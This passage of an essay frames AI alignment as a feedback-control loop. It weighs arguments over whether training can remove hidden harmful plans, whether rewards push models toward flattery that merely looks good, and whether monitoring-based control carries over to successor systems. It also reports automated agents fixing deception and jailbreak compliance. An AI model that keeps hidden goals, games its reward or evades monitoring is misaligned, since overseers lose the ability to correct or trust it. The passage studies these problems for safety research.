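The commenter is right about the main difficulty, which Perrier's linear model also had because its controller needed to know the target weights in advance. But the commenter overstates what gradient descent could do with a good measurement. If the only trustworthy test were a week-long audit by experts, developers would get about 50 scores a year, far too few for a training run with thousands of updates. They would still have to decide how strongly to react to each score and how to allow for its age. Control theory can help with both of those decisions, but not with deciding what the auditors should look for.

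Tests also become less reliable once developers use them to choose between models. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good fixes whose test scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring fix will score about 3.7 points above the average, although it is no better than the others. The team could discover this by running a second test that it hadn't used to choose the fix. If it then uses the second test to choose fixes as well, it will need a third to evaluate them reliably.

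### "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make the most confident case for retraining as the loop's actuator in their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%. They begin by comparing training a network to raising a child. Parents can reward, punish and set an example, but they can't see the connections in a child's brain or calculate how to change them, and the child may do the opposite of what they intended.

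Developers can read every weight in a network, and backpropagation computes which way to move each one. Belrose, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, describes it as improving a network's performance "on any criterion we specify". She and Pope call this *white-box* optimisation. They argue that a network could hardly keep a secret harmful plan through training, because gradient descent would repurpose the circuitry behind the plan to improve performance. Developers can also restore a model to an earlier state and repeat an experiment exactly, which psychologists cannot do with people.

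Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, replied that having the weights is very different from understanding them. He added that people studying how networks work would probably learn how to make them more capable before learning how to align them, so somebody would have to hold back on capabilities in the meantime.

Pope answered that Soares had misunderstood. The white-box argument is about optimisation, which works even if the person running it does not know how the network functions. Pope is right about this. Computing the gradients for the small example network did not require knowing what its weights represented.

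But if the developers don't need to understand the network, the result depends on the criterion they choose. Backpropagation determines how to change each weight to lower a given loss, but the developers have to choose a loss that produces the intended behaviour. In the refusal model, the gradients for both weights were zero whether the model followed the intended rule or the keyword filter. The developers could have switched it from one rule to the other in a single step by changing the weights directly, but only if they had known that they needed to.

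The argument about secret plans has the same gap. Training tends to remove circuitry that prevents a better score. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Sam Marks agreed that gradient-based training makes it harder for a network to keep machinery that doesn't help it earn reward. But if circuitry doesn't increase the loss on the training data, the loss supplies no gradient to remove it. For this case, Belrose relies on gradient descent's real tendency to favour simple solutions, but nobody can say how strong that tendency is in a particular large model.

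Marks's main concern was the difference between answers that look good to the people judging them and answers those people would want if they knew everything about the answers. If a reward systematically favours the first kind, a network's natural bias toward simple or humanlike values won't help, because training will push against it. Developers could stop training before this pressure has much effect, but then they would need some reason to think the model was already aligned well enough.

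Current language models keep the same weights while they work on a problem. Byrnes objected that a future system might keep learning as it works, as people do. Even reading a newspaper would then change its weights, so earlier experiments would describe a system with different weights. In reply, Belrose proposed letting the system learn during the experiments too, in a range of environments, and observing what happens. This is a sensible way to extend the testing, and it works to the extent that what the system learns in the experiments resembles what it will learn in use.

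### Turning the dial the wrong way

Millidge requires only that an actuator push in a known direction, which is much less than Belrose and Pope promise. A controller can use a dial marked "go left" without knowing exactly how far it moves a vehicle, as long as turning it further moves the vehicle further left. If the dial instead moves the vehicle to the right, feedback makes every error worse.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in the opposite direction from the one intended. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, it refused far fewer of them afterward. A test could reveal the reversal, but a developer who relied on the falling loss would have continued the training.

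The actuators also have to be able to correct every way the system can drift. Besides ordinary training, Millidge's list includes steering a model's internal values, editing particular facts and removing concepts. With enough tools, developers can probably produce almost any behaviour they can specify and test. But correcting one behaviour can disturb others, so the sensor has to measure side effects as well as the target behaviour.

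### One generation controlling the next

Belrose and Pope extend their case to systems more capable than people. They argue that each generation of controllable AI systems can help control the next, so they expect the process to continue indefinitely. In this retraining loop, AI systems take over part of the developers' job.

Ryan Greenblatt, also commenting on Byrnes's essay, distinguished two meanings of "control". If each generation can ensure that the next shares its values, the argument works. But developers might achieve a weaker form of control, using monitoring and other safeguards to get useful work from a system without trusting it. That control would not automatically carry over to the next generation, because a system that is safe only under supervision can't be relied on to supervise its successor.

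Even the stronger version requires very reliable handovers. If each handover independently had a 99% chance of success, 20 in a row would have an 82% chance of all succeeding. To keep the total risk of failure at 1%, each could fail only about once in 2,000 times. This calculation assumes that a failed handover is final. A feedback loop is supposed to let later rounds detect and repair failures, and if they can, the loop can tolerate many more of them. The disagreement is therefore about whether people, or AI systems they trust, could recognise a failed handover.

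Greenblatt saw real promise in using AI systems of roughly human ability for safety research, since they could work quickly and cheaply in large numbers. He suggested that avoiding catastrophe from slightly more capable systems could take the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years. Fitting those 150,000 researcher-years into two years would require the equivalent of 75,000 such researchers. Vladimir Nesov replied that AI systems would speed up capabilities research as well, so faster safety research wouldn't make the race easier to win.

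### When the measurements are old

A retraining loop can fail even when its tests are accurate and retraining reliably changes the model as intended, because it reacts to old information. Testing and preparing new data take time. If development continues in the meantime, each correction is based on an earlier version of the model.

Suppose that the error in the earlier example is sycophancy. A positive value means that the model flatters its users, and a negative one that it contradicts them for no good reason. The error starts at 1 and grows by 10% a round, and each correction is half of the measured error. With measurements three rounds old, the first correction arrives in the fourth round:

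| Round | Error without correction | Error with current measurements | Error with measurements three rounds old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.006 | −1.79 |
| 14 | 3.80 | 0.0008 | 0.42 |
| 18 | 5.56 | 0.0001 | 2.41 |

After six rounds, the delayed loop appears to have corrected the model's flattery. But the developers' measurements still show the flattery of rounds 3 to 5, so they keep training against it and the model becomes contrary. By the time their tests show this, they have overshot by more than the original error, and the swings keep growing.

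To find the largest correction that avoids this, treat the error as a point moving around a circle of radius 1, as with delayed gradients, and let it advance by an angle θ each round. Growth alone would carry the point out to a distance of 1.1 from the centre, and the correction has to bring it back to its next position on the circle. The correction points directly away from where the point was d rounds ago, so it can't change the point's distance from the line through that old position and the centre. This gives:

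1.1 × sin(d × θ) = sin((d + 1) × θ)

The length of the correction follows from the triangle with sides 1.1 and 1 and an angle of θ between them:

limit² = 1.1² + 1² − 2 × 1.1 × cos θ

For a delay of three rounds, θ is about 21.7 degrees and the limit is about 0.41, so removing half of the measured error is too much.

Corrections can also be too weak. If they remove less than 10% of the error, they don't keep up with its growth. That leaves a range of safe strengths, which narrows as the delay increases:

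| Delay in rounds | Weakest correction that works | Strongest correction that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 10 | none | none |

With a delay of three rounds, removing a fifth of the measured error works. The error falls to 0.40 after ten rounds, overshoots by about 0.15 and dies away. With a delay of ten rounds, no fixed strength works. When the swings are very slow, the sines in the formula nearly equal their angles, so the two limits meet where 1.1 × d = d + 1, which gives d = 10. In general, this kind of correction is possible only if the delay in rounds times the growth per round is less than 1. If the error grew by 25% a round, a delay of four rounds would be too long.

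Engineers have better methods than a fixed correction. Millidge suggests derivative action, which responds to the trend in the error. A developer who knew that the error grew by exactly 10% a round, and the effect of every correction since the last measurement, could calculate the current error and base the next correction on it. But this requires a good model of the plant, and feedback was appealing because it could work with a rough one.

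### Pausing between rounds

The example counts delay in rounds, not days, so if the developers wait for the test results before starting the next round, the delay is zero, even if the tests take six months. This supports Millidge's sixth step. Unlike a rocket, which keeps moving while its engineers think, a model stored on disk doesn't drift. He adds that a system whose values are mostly right should not mind waiting, and that if each round involves weeks or months of retraining, people will have time to examine the results anyway.

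Waiting between rounds is difficult because other developers may not wait. Millidge himself considers a halt to AI progress very unlikely, given how much money has gone into it, and a company that stopped for months between rounds would face the same pressure. Byrnes points out more generally that an easy technical solution doesn't help if people don't use it. Whether the loop can be faster than the drift therefore depends partly on competition and regulation, which no single company can set.

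Belrose argues that a halt to all development would force researchers to test their ideas on existing models, so they would learn little about the next ones. Meanwhile, hardware would improve. If the performance a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it rises 16-fold in ten years, and the end of the halt could bring a sudden jump in capabilities. In the example's terms, that would be one very large round instead of several small ones. Belrose agrees with the pessimists that small steps are needed, because she thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, which leave little time to evaluate a system, work out a correction and apply it.

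### Automated repairs

One commenter on Millidge's essay guessed that more than 80% of feedback control would consist of human oversight and AI systems that help align the next AI system. Developers have begun to test the use of AI systems for this purpose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that leading AI models already contribute to the development of their successors, and examines whether they can also help with alignment research.

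*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that repairs safety failures in language models by fine-tuning them, with little human involvement. The agent reduced the rate of failures such as sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules). It did better than methods that don't adapt to their results, as one would expect from a feedback loop.

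A larger test followed in August 2026. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude worked on ten chosen failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. It proposed changes to a model's training, tested the results and tried again. For all ten, it found fixes that improved the model's scores on the relevant benchmarks without making the model less capable.

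Anthropic measures a method's success by how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score it closes. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would rise to 94 in the first case and 68 in the second. The automated researchers reached their result through repeated testing, so the difference may reflect the number of attempts as well as the quality of the ideas.

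Repeated testing also creates the selection problem, in which a fix wins partly because it suits the test. Two checks suggest that this was not the main reason the best methods succeeded. First, the methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not used during its search, and in Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Second, they remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had worked on, which matters when the model in the loop grows from round to round. The results come from the company that makes Claude, and independent researchers would need to repeat them.

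This is good evidence for Millidge's actuator. Once a failure has a name and a benchmark, an automated loop can find a training method that greatly reduces it, often enough to make the search worthwhile. It also supports the commenter's claim that control theory would be unnecessary if the distance from the set-point could be measured. These ten failures already had measurements, and trial and error was enough. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, so such a loop would have had nothing to work on until users complained.

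Developers can also act on a test result without retraining the model. For example, if a new model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, they can cancel its release. This works like a boiler's safety cut-out, which switches the boiler off when it gets too hot, without identifying the cause or restoring the right temperature. Similarly, developers can hold a model back without knowing how to retrain it, but they need a test that it can fail.
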